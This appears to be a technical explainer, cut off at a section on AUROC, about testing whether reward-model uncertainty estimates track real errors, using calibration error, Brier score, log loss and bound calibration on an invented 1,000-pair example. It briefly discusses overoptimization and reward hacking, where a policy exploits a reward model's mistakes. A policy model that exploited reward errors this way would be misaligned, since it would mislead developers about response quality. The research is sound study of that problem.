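# Metrics for whether reward-model uncertainty tracks true error

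## Reward models, their uncertainty, and what counts as an error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a single number, the reward, which is supposed to be higher for better responses. AI developers train reward models on human or AI judgements of quality, then use the reward in place of the judges, because paying people to read every response in a training run would cost too much. Developers use the reward in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays fixed and generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

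Reward models make mistakes, and some also output an uncertainty estimate, which would be useful if it were high where the reward is wrong. Metrics for testing this include calibration error, AUROC, risk–coverage curves and rank correlation with a better reward. These metrics rely on different definitions of error, so evaluators have to define error before choosing a metric.

### How preference pairs train a reward model

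People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to mark one response on a scale. Most training data therefore consist of preference pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe. Take a language model, attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and score both responses separately. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then converts the two scores into a probability:

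P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 2.3 and response B scores 1.3. The difference is 1, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, the training step moves the two scores toward each other.

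The model's verdict on a pair is the response with the higher score. Its confidence is the probability the formula gives to that verdict, a number from 0.5 to 1. In the example, the verdict is A and the confidence is 0.73.

Overoptimization means raising the reward until true quality levels off or falls because the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it under reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

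A common remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the reward wherever the reward model is unsure. One rule averages the scores of several reward models and subtracts a multiple of their variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule and its alternatives from a single formula, and states that for all of them the variance is useful only if it tracks the reward model's actual lack of knowledge. Otherwise, the rule penalizes some good responses and spares some bad ones, more or less at random.

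### Kinds of uncertainty score

An uncertainty score is any number meant to be higher where the reward model is more likely to be wrong, or wrong by more. The simplest is low confidence, which requires no extra computation in a Bradley–Terry reward model because a small margin between two scores means a confidence near 0.5. This is the only uncertainty score a standard reward model with one output provides, and it is defined only for pairs of responses.

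Ensembles estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models. A developer trains models that differ in some random respect, scores the same response with each, and takes the variance or standard deviation of the scores. How much the models differ depends largely on how much compute the developer is willing to use. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each copy on its own random half of the data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. To use less compute, developers attach several small output layers to one shared network, or run a single network repeatedly with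 random parts of it switched off.

All members of an ensemble can make the same mistake in the same direction, and the spread of their scores does not reveal this shared error. Small ensembles also give only a rough estimate of their own variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of that estimate at about 71% for five members with normally distributed scores, and the same formula gives 47% for ten.

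Other methods produce upper and lower bounds on the reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, computes these bounds as r + βu and r − βu, where r and u are the score and uncertainty that each reward model outputs, and β sets the width. The uncertainty u can be an ensemble's standard deviation. It can also come from a Bayesian output layer, which has a normal distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so u grows for responses unlike those in the training data.

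Bounds on two scores give bounds on a preference probability. The margin between A and B is largest when A's score is at its upper bound and B's is at its lower bound, and smallest in the reverse case. With the earlier scores of 2.3 and 1.3, u = 0.4 for both responses and β = 1, the margin lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the probability that A is better lies between 0.55 and 0.86. *RewardUQ* counts a verdict as confident when the two intervals do not overlap. This verdict is confident because A's interval runs from 1.9 to 2.7 and B's from 0.9 to 1.7. Doubling β would make the intervals overlap without any change in the scores or the evidence behind them, so a count of confident verdicts means little unless the tester also reports β.

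*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead constructs an interval by training a model to predict quantiles of the reward. It then uses a separate calibration set to find how wide the interval must be to cover a chosen share of rewards.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A reward model's confidence on a pair of responses can be 0.5 for two reasons. The model may have been trained on too little relevant data, and more data would remove this epistemic uncertainty. Or raters may be evenly split on the pair, and this aleatoric uncertainty would remain because more data would only confirm the split.

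In principle, an ensemble can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose all ten members of one ensemble give A a probability of 0.5, while in another ensemble five members give 0.9 and five give 0.1. Both ensembles average 0.5, so they have the same confidence and the same total variance of the yes-or-no label, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *RewardUQ* sets out a standard identity that splits this total into the variance of the members' probabilities (the epistemic part) and the average of p(1 − p) across members (the aleatoric part). The epistemic and aleatoric parts are 0 and 0.25 for the unanimous ensemble, and 0.16 and 0.09 for the divided one.

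Testers need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because they correspond to different errors. Aleatoric uncertainty is high on close calls, where even a perfect reward model will often disagree with the next rater. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which makes the reward model's own probability or score wrong. Gleave and Irving judged that aleatoric uncertainty in their comparisons of text summaries varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. Low confidence on such data would mostly indicate close calls.

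How to divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is partly a modelling choice. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and assigns all the randomness to the label, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several annotators' scores for the same item and treats their disagreement as aleatoric, and it treats disagreement among an ensemble of value-estimating networks as epistemic. The paper also assumes that some function of uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's error. This may not hold for a particular reward model, so a developer should test it before basing a penalty on it.

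### Three definitions of error

The simplest definition of an error is a wrong verdict, where the reward model picks B but the reference label, which the test treats as true, is A. Each verdict is either right or wrong, and the error rate is the share that are wrong. (*RewardUQ* counts an exact tie in scores as wrong.) AUROC and risk–coverage curves both follow from this definition. AUROC is here the probability that a random wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. Risk–coverage curves plot the error rate among the remaining verdicts as the reward model withholds the most uncertain ones. The definition ignores severity, so misranking two nearly equal responses counts as much as preferring gibberish.

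A tester can instead measure error as the gap between the reward model's probability and the share of raters who prefer a response. If 60% of raters prefer response A, a reward model that gives A a probability of 0.95 has the right verdict but is off by 0.35. A model that gives A a probability of 0.45 has the wrong verdict but is off by only 0.15. Two reward models can therefore rank in opposite order under the two definitions of error.

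This definition relies on a probability that nobody can observe, since one label on one pair is only a yes or a no. Testers usually pool pairs with similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each pool with the share of correct verdicts, which is the basis of calibration error. Gleave and Irving instead trained a labeler on the full set of human preferences, drew artificial labels from its probabilities, and trained their ensemble on a subset of the data with those labels. This gave them a true probability for every pair. They defined error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the labeler's, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two are identical. Because each pair has its own error, a tester can correlate error with uncertainty directly, without pooling.

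The remaining kind of error is a wrong score. The gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as true quality, and the reward gap is the difference between the reward model's score and the gold reward. Unlike a wrong verdict, a gap has a size. It also applies to single responses, which suits RLHF and best-of-n sampling because both favour responses with high scores. The corresponding metric is a rank correlation, which is high when responses with larger uncertainty scores also have larger gaps. However, a tester cannot get the gap by subtracting one raw score from the other.

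### Why raw scores do not compare

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the training loss. Training on pairs therefore leaves one additive constant per prompt undetermined, and different reward models end up with different constants by accident.

Offsets between members' scores can badly distort an ensemble's uncertainty score. Suppose one member scores A and B at 2.3 and 1.3, and another scores them at 7.3 and 6.3. Both members agree that A is better by 1 point, but the sample variance of A's score is 12.5, all of it due to the offset. A pure offset inflates the spread of every response to the prompt by the same amount, so it does little harm when a tester compares responses within one prompt. It does a lot of harm when the test pools many prompts,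 as most tests do, because the offsets then affect which prompts look uncertain.

Real ensembles show the effect. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, ran a ten-member ensemble on four sets of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. For each pair, they computed the variance across members of the preferred response's score and of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. Taking the difference cancels any constant that a member adds to both scores. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

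| RewardBench set | Mean variance of single score | Mean variance of score difference | Second variance as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 56% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 28% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 2% |

If the scores of the two responses varied independently and by the same amount, their difference would have twice the variance of a single score. On Reasoning that would be about 9.4, roughly a hundred times the 0.09 in the table. Nearly all of the single-score spread on Reasoning is therefore shared by both responses and doesn't affect which one the ensemble prefers. The choice of measure also changes how the sets rank, since the ensemble members agree most on Chat when measured by single scores but least when measured by differences.

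I would be wrong to read the Reasoning figure as reassurance.

The ten members are linear output layers on one frozen network, Gemma-2B-it, so they can differ only in how they weight a shared representation. Members with separate pretraining might disagree more. Members can also all make the same error, so their agreement on Reasoning pairs (a variance of 0.09) doesn't show that they are accurate.

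A tester can avoid offsets by computing the spread of score differences, and a developer can remove them during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores toward a centre of zero and so determines the offset. They point out that without such a step, the median or minimum of an ensemble's scores is meaningless. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles of output layers and describes it as crucial and often overlooked.

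To measure the reward gap, the scores must share a zero point and a unit. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the initial policy's average reward was zero, and scaled the gold rewards to unit variance. They also rescaled the other reward models' scores to fit a validation set of soft labels (probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels). One shift per reward model is enough to compare averages over a fixed set of prompts, but it does not remove offsets that vary by prompt. Measuring gaps on single responses therefore requires centring the scores within each prompt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by measuring reward gains from the mean over all sampled responses to the prompt, and divides them by a fixed standard deviation of the gold reward.

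Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt at 5, 6, 7 and 10, and their gold rewards are −1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting each set's mean gives −2, −1, 0 and 3 for the reward model and −1, 0, 1 and 0 for the gold reward. The gaps between them, reward model minus gold, are −1, −1, −1 and 3, so the reward model overrates the response that best-of-4 sampling would keep. If a validation set shows that the reward model's scores are spread twice as wide as they should be, halving the centred scores changes the gaps to 0, −0.5, −1 and 1.5. The three tied gaps now differ, which would change a rank correlation between uncertainty and gap size. Such a correlation is hard to interpret unless the testers state how they rescaled the scores.

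### Where the truth comes from

Fresh human labels come closest to what a reward model is supposed to predict, but they contain mistakes and are slow to collect. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, labeling 1,000 pairs takes about 83 hours. A gold reward model, usually a larger one, can score any number of responses quickly, but it is only a stand-in for human judgment. The one that Eisenstein and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 71.5% of held-out pairs in their helpfulness data. An exact checker, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, makes very few mistakes, but it works only where answers can be checked and cannot rank two correct responses.

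A gold reward model can also share errors with the model under test. Eisenstein and colleagues warn of this in their own set-up, where the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models. They added a second judge that was not trained on those data.

Testing requires data that was not used for training or rescaling. A reward model fits its training pairs better than new ones, and a rescaling that minimizes the mismatch on one set will look too good on that set. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses separate training and calibration sets, and a fair test of the resulting intervals needs a third set. Data used to choose β or pick the best of several methods must also be kept out of the test. Splitting the data by prompt is safer than splitting it by pair, since two pairs from one prompt may share a response.

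### A test with 1,000 pairs

In this invented example, a tester runs a reward model on 1,000 preference pairs with reference labels, and the verdicts fall at five levels of confidence, with 200 pairs at each. The second column shows the score margin that produces each confidence level under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Confidence | Score margin | Pairs | Wrong verdicts | Correct verdicts | Share wrong |
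|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 200 | 45 | 155 | 22.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 200 | 25 | 175 | 12.5% |
| All | | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The error rate is 30%. The uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, so it ranges from 0.45 in the first row to 0.05 in the fifth, and wrong verdicts become rarer as it falls. The example treats the reference labels as correct, although real labels always contain some errors. Its pairs are ordinary responses from a policy not yet optimized against this reward model. The example has verdicts and confidences but no gold rewards, so it can be used to compute calibration error, AUROC and risk–coverage curves, but not a reward gap.

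## Testing preference probabilities with calibration error

If a reward model gives 200 verdicts a confidence of 0.75, about 150 should be right. In the running example, only 140 are. A reward model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level of confidence, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the mismatch. ECE measures error in the probabilities, so a wrong verdict at confidence 0.55 does not count against the reward model as long as about 45% of the verdicts at that confidence are wrong.

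The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the verdicts into groups, or bins, by confidence. The bins usually have equal width, such as 0.5 to 0.6.
2. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right).
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Multiply each difference by the bin's share of all verdicts, and add up the results.

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

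Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and n is the total. The running example already has five groups of 200, so each has a weight of 0.2.

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| ECE | | | 0.050 |

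The ECE is 0.05. Confidence is never below accuracy in this table, so the reward model is overconfident, especially in its two most confident groups. ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because an underconfident model with gaps of the same size between confidence and accuracy would also have an ECE of 0.05.

A reliability diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident by plotting each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The example's points start on the diagonal at 0.55 and then fall below it, ending at a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.875. A useful diagram also shows how many verdicts each bin holds, since a large gap in a bin of six verdicts is weak evidence of miscalibration.

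### Flipped copies of each pair

The order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary. A reward model that gives A a 0.75 probability of being preferred to B also gives B a 0.25 probability of being preferred to A. But preference datasets usually store the preferred response in a fixed position, which can invalidate a calibration test.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes the problem with using the probability of the response labelled as preferred as the confidence. The verdict is correct by definition whenever that probability is above 0.5 and wrong whenever it is below, so any reward model has 100% accuracy in the upper half of the diagram and zero in the lower half. On the running example, this procedure gives an "ECE" of 0.25, which is the average of one minus the model's confidence in its own verdict, and the result would be the same if all 1,000 verdicts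 were wrong.

They solve this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with a label of 1 if the first response is better and 0 if it is not. The 200 verdicts at confidence 0.75 become 400 entries. Half have a probability of 0.75, and 70% of these have the label 1. The other half have a probability of 0.25, and 30% of these have the label 1. Both halves are off by 0.05, and the ECE of the whole set remains 0.05. As Shen and colleagues note, taking the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence, as the table above does, gives the same ECE. The flipped copies extend the diagram to the whole range from 0 to 1.

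This diagram is symmetric about its centre, so the meaning of a point above or below the diagonal depends on which half it is in. *RewardUQ* explains that overconfidence appears as a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, while underconfidence appears as an S-shaped curve. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) put the preferred option second in every pair and report that their diagrams therefore cover only half of the probability range.

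If the test data includes a flipped copy of each pair, the number of bins should be even. When a tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal bins, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and contains both copies of every pair that falls in it. The average probability and the share of labels equal to 1 are then both exactly 0.5, so the bin's difference is zero however badly calibrated the model is on pairs with probabilities near 0.5. Ten bins avoid this problem because 0.5 is a boundary between two bins.

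### Bins, sample size and confidence intervals

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Merging two bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in the other. Splitting bins exposes this cancellation, but leaves fewer verdicts in each bin, which makes each bin's measured accuracy noisier. Some testers use bins with equal numbers of verdicts instead of equal widths to avoid nearly empty bins.

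The weight given to each bin also affects the measured error. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, studied process reward models, which score a partial solution by the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. For a small language model's attempts at problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, they report an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.49 for a variant that weights all bins equally.

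A small test set makes ECE too high on average. Even if a reward model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin will differ from the confidence by chance, and ECE takes the absolute value of each difference, so these differences can't cancel out. For a bin of n verdicts with true accuracy p, the average chance difference is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.024 for 200 verdicts at 0.75. A perfectly calibrated reward model with the running example's five confidence levels would get an average ECE of about 0.022 on 1,000 pairs and about 0.07 on 100 pairs. An ECE of 0.05 on 100 pairs would therefore not be evidence of miscalibration. On 1,000 pairs it is good evidence of overconfidence, since the gap between mean confidence (0.75) and overall accuracy (0.70) is almost four times its standard error.

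A tester can find this noise floor by drawing artificial labels from the reward model's own probabilities, which makes the model calibrated by construction, and computing ECE against those labels. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a calibrated model would produce on a test of that size.

The usual way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap. The tester draws a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, computes ECE, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The tester should draw whole prompts, with all their pairs, because a reward model that misunderstands a prompt may get several of its pairs wrong. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from 250 prompts with four pairs each, and correctness had a correlation of 0.3 within prompts. The standard error of the accuracy would be 2.0 percentage points, but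 treating the pairs as independent would give 1.4. Flipped copies must also stay with their originals, since 2,000 entries made from 1,000 pairs contain no more information than the 1,000 pairs. Resampling adds noise that pushes ECE up further, so an interval is easier to interpret next to the simulated floor.

### What a low ECE can hide

Suppose another reward model reaches the same 1,000 verdicts but gives every one a confidence of 0.70. All the verdicts fall in one bin and 70% of them are right, so the ECE is exactly 0, which is better than the original model's. But the new model's uncertainty score is 0.30 on every pair, so it can't distinguish errors from correct verdicts. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures can reward a predictor that returns the average success rate whatever the input.

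The constant model's perfect ECE also depends on the test set. On a harder set of pairs where 40% of its verdicts were wrong, it would still predict 0.70, and its ECE would be 0.10.

Real reward models can move part of the way toward this extreme. When Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the training labels, the ECE of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The noise pushed the model's probabilities toward 0.5, which offset its overconfidence. Across four base models, reward models trained on the noisy UltraFeedback labels kept 93% to 95% of their peak accuracy. Adding label noise is still not a sensible way to improve a model's uncertainty, even though it lowered the calibration error. Gleave and Irving also found good calibration in an ensemble whose uncertainty tracked its error only weakly.

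ECE pools all verdicts with similar confidence, so it can hide opposite errors in different kinds of prompt. For example, among verdicts with a confidence of 0.75, a reward model might be right 85% of the time on chat and 65% of the time on mathematics. If the test contained equal numbers of each, the bin's accuracy would be 75% and its calibration error would be zero. Computing ECE for each category reveals these errors, but the estimates are noisier because each uses fewer verdicts.

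Rankings of more than two responses raise a related problem. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define calibration for whole rankings, for parts of rankings, and for the top few places. They prove that calibration on whole rankings implies the other kinds, but calibration on parts, such as pairs, doesn't guarantee calibration on whole rankings or for the top places. A low ECE on pairs therefore doesn't establish that a reward model accurately estimates the probability that its top choice among 16 responses is the best.

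Thies and colleagues also found that the calibration of RLHF reward models correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with benchmark accuracy. Part of this correlation follows from how ECE is calculated. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so any gain in accuracy at the same confidence lowers ECE by the same amount.

### Brier score and log loss

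The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At confidence 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a correct verdict and 0.9025 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The running example scores 0.1995 and the constant model 0.21, so the running example ranks better on the Brier score but worse on ECE.

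Log loss is the Bradley–Terry training loss averaged over the test pairs, with the reference label in place of the rater's choice. The running example has a log loss of 0.591, and the constant model 0.611. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong verdict has a log loss of 4.6 at confidence 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, while its Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. A few wrong verdicts with extreme margins can therefore dominate the average log loss.

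Neither score needs bins or flipped copies, because reversing a pair changes both the probability and the label and leaves the cost the same. Bins are useful for explaining the result, since they split each score into three parts:

score = base term − discrimination + miscalibration

The base term is the score a model would get if its confidence in every verdict equaled its overall accuracy. With an overall accuracy of 0.70, the Brier score's base term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Discrimination measures how much accuracy varies between groups, which for the Brier score is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and 0.70. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Log loss splits into the same three terms, with logarithmic distances instead of squared ones.

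| Model and score | Score | Base term | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, Brier | 0.1995 | 0.2100 | 0.0138 | 0.0033 |
| Constant 0.70, Brier | 0.2100 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0 |
| Running example, log loss | 0.591 | 0.611 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| Constant 0.70, log loss | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |

The running example has a better Brier score than the constant model because its discrimination outweighs its miscalibration. The score is only 5% lower, even though the example's error rate falls from 45% in the least confident group to 12.5% in the most confident one. Most of the score comes from the base term, which depends on accuracy alone, so Brier scores from test sets with different error rates are hard to compare. As Park and colleagues point out, even a perfectly calibrated model gets a Brier score of zero only if it is also certain and always right.

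ECE and the Brier score can rank methods differently in practice too. Zhou and Biyik tested five methods of estimating uncertainty in small reward models for simulated robots. On a walking task, their own method had the lowest ECE but came second on Brier score, behind an ensemble used to select pairs for labeling.

### The scale of the margins

Calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every margin in the running example by 0.7 changes the confidence levels to about 0.54, 0.61, 0.68, 0.77 and 0.89, and lowers ECE from 0.05 to 0.011. The verdicts and their ranking by uncertainty stay the same. This correction is called temperature scaling, and the tester has to choose the factor on separate data.

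The scale of the scores matters only for some uses. Park and colleagues note that best-of-n sampling doesn't need calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also uses their size. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model for software-writing agents, treats the score of a single attempt as its probability of success and argues that calibration errors bias the training updates. If attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed only half the time, training reinforces them as though they were 0.2 better than they are. However, an error that is the same on every attempt cancels out of the average update, so the harm comes from errors that differ between attempts, and ECE does not distinguish the two.

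Testers sometimes rescale scores because different reward models use different units. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, multiplied the score differences so that the largest in the test set corresponded to a confidence of 0.99, a margin of about 4.6. This makes the ECE of the whole test depend on one extreme pair.

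In the running example, the largest margin is 2.94, so the rule multiplies every margin by 1.56 and ECE rises to 0.115. If one of the 1,000 pairs had a margin of 10, the rule would shrink every margin by more than half, the model would look underconfident, and ECE would be about 0.06. With a margin of 20 on that pair, ECE would be about 0.126. The other 999 pairs are the same in all three cases. A scaling factor chosen to minimize log loss on held-out pairs would be far more stable.

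Zhai and colleagues report ECEs from 0.480 to 0.515 for reward models with accuracies from 0.685 to 0.720. These figures are too high to be ordinary calibration errors. Confidence in a verdict is never below 0.5, so ECE can exceed 0.5 only if the verdicts in some bin are right less than half the time. The likely cause is their formula, which compares accuracy with the probability of the preferred response instead of the confidence in the verdict, a mistake Shen and colleagues describe. Zhai and colleagues conclude that their ensembles improve calibration. On the smaller of two base models, ECE was 0.485 for a single fully trained model and 0.480 for an ensemble. Given the formula and the rescaling, this difference of 0.005 is not evidence that ensembles improve calibration.

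### Calibration of upper and lower bounds

Some reward models give an interval for each preference probability, and a tester can check whether the intervals are honest. *RewardUQ* introduces the expected bound calibration error (EBCE). The tester sorts the pairs, including flipped copies, into bins by their lower bound. In each bin, the error is the amount by which the average lower bound exceeds the observed share of preferences, or zero if it doesn't. EBCE is the weighted average of these errors:

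EBCE = Σ (n_b / n) × max(lower bound_b − observed share_b, 0)

Upper bounds don't need a separate test. If A beats B with a probability of at most 0.9, then B beats A with a probability of at least 0.1, so the flipped copies already include every upper bound as a lower bound.

If the running example had bounds 0.05 on either side of each confidence, the lower bounds for the verdicts would be 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Only the last two exceed the observed accuracies (0.775 and 0.875), each by 0.025. None of the flipped copies violates its bound. The two groups that violate their bounds each make up a tenth of the doubled set, so EBCE is 0.1 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.005.

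Widening the bounds to 0.10 on either side lowers EBCE to 0. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would do the same, although they carry no information. EBCE penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so any report of EBCE needs to include the average width. *RewardUQ* uses a width multiplier β of 2 for its ensemble of small output networks and 0.5 for its Bayesian output layer, so a difference in EBCE between the two methods partly reflects the chosen multipliers. The paper also includes a ranking score that discourages wide bounds by rewarding confident correct verdicts.

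EBCE also averages within bins, so a lower bound that is far too high for half the pairs in a bin can still pass if it is low enough for the other half.

### Calibration results for recent reward models

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 small output networks on a frozen language model; an ensemble of eight sets of low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to the network's layers); 20 runs of one model, each with random parts of its final internal state switched off; and a Bayesian linear output layer. The researchers started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They then trained these models on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000), and tested them on RewardBench.

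When choosing settings such as the learning rate, the researchers kept only those that produced reward models with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01 on about 1,000 UltraFeedback validation pairs. From these, they picked the settings with the best ranking score. The reported results therefore describe reward models selected partly for calibration.

With the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, all the methods had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01 on RewardBench. Across all models and datasets, ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of output networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where EBCE rose sharply. The researchers suspect that overfitting caused the increase.

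These figures are respectable, but similar calibration doesn't make the methods' uncertainty equally useful. The smaller models' probabilities clustered around 0.5, and a model can keep its ECE low this way without identifying many errors. When the smaller models made confident predictions, they were slightly overconfident. The researchers also attribute the diminishing gains in ranking score from larger models to greater overconfidence. They computed calibration error within each RewardBench category and then averaged across categories, so opposite errors in different categories are less likely to cancel.

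*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports lower calibration error from a different kind of reward model, which gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good tiers. They computed ECE over these tiers on RewardBench, using tier labels that GPT-4o and human checkers had verified.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE |
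|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Ordinal reward model trained with tier labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The last figure is close to the 0.05 of the running example, but the two are not comparable, because one concerns the quality tier of single responses and the other concerns which response in a pair is better. According to the paper, training with tier labels prevents overconfidence. A simpler explanation is that the trained model may be just as confident as the untrained one and right more often. From the first row to the last, ECE falls by 21.5 percentage points and accuracy rises by 21.3. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence would be about 96% in each case. The improvement would still be real, but it would come from better answers rather than more cautious probabilities. A reliability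 diagram with the mean confidence would show which explanation is correct.

### Calibration under distribution shift

A calibration result applies to the kind of data it was measured on. In an early experiment, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how calibration changes on unfamiliar text (*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*). They took a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a set of English summaries with human preferences, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The rows with translations show averages over the three languages.

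| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. Translating only the prompts even lowered ECE while accuracy fell slightly.

LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. With moderate damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration got worse. With severe damage, confidence fell too, and ECE ended up lower than on the original text. Like the constant model, a reward model that gives about 0.5 to pairs of incoherent responses and is right about half the time is well calibrated but useless. The researchers doubt that the original preference labels still apply to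 text so badly damaged. The reward model is also old and small by current standards, so the percentages are of historical interest, but ECE can improve as a model fails regardless of which model is used.

More recently, Park and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on math solutions by six language models. They estimated the true probability of success from each partial solution by completing it many times. ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, a standard set of problems, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. It was higher on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six language models, rising from 0.11 to 0.51 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reward model's errors were mostly overestimates.

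They then retrained the output layer on 500 problems from the MATH training set to predict quantiles of the success probability. On AIME, ECE fell below 0.10 for all six models. Temperature scaling and two other simple corrections did not reliably bring ECE that low. These corrections apply the same adjustment to every score, while the retrained layer can use the content of the problem and the position of the reasoning step.

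The best of these results shows why ECE should be reported with other metrics. For the weakest language model, ECE on AIME fell from 0.236 to 0.004. But that model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in a single attempt, so a predictor could get almost the same ECE by giving every attempt a probability near zero. The equal-weight variant of ECE was still 0.13, which suggests that the few attempts with higher predicted probabilities remained poorly calibrated.

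## Detecting wrong verdicts with AUROC, and the effect of the error rate
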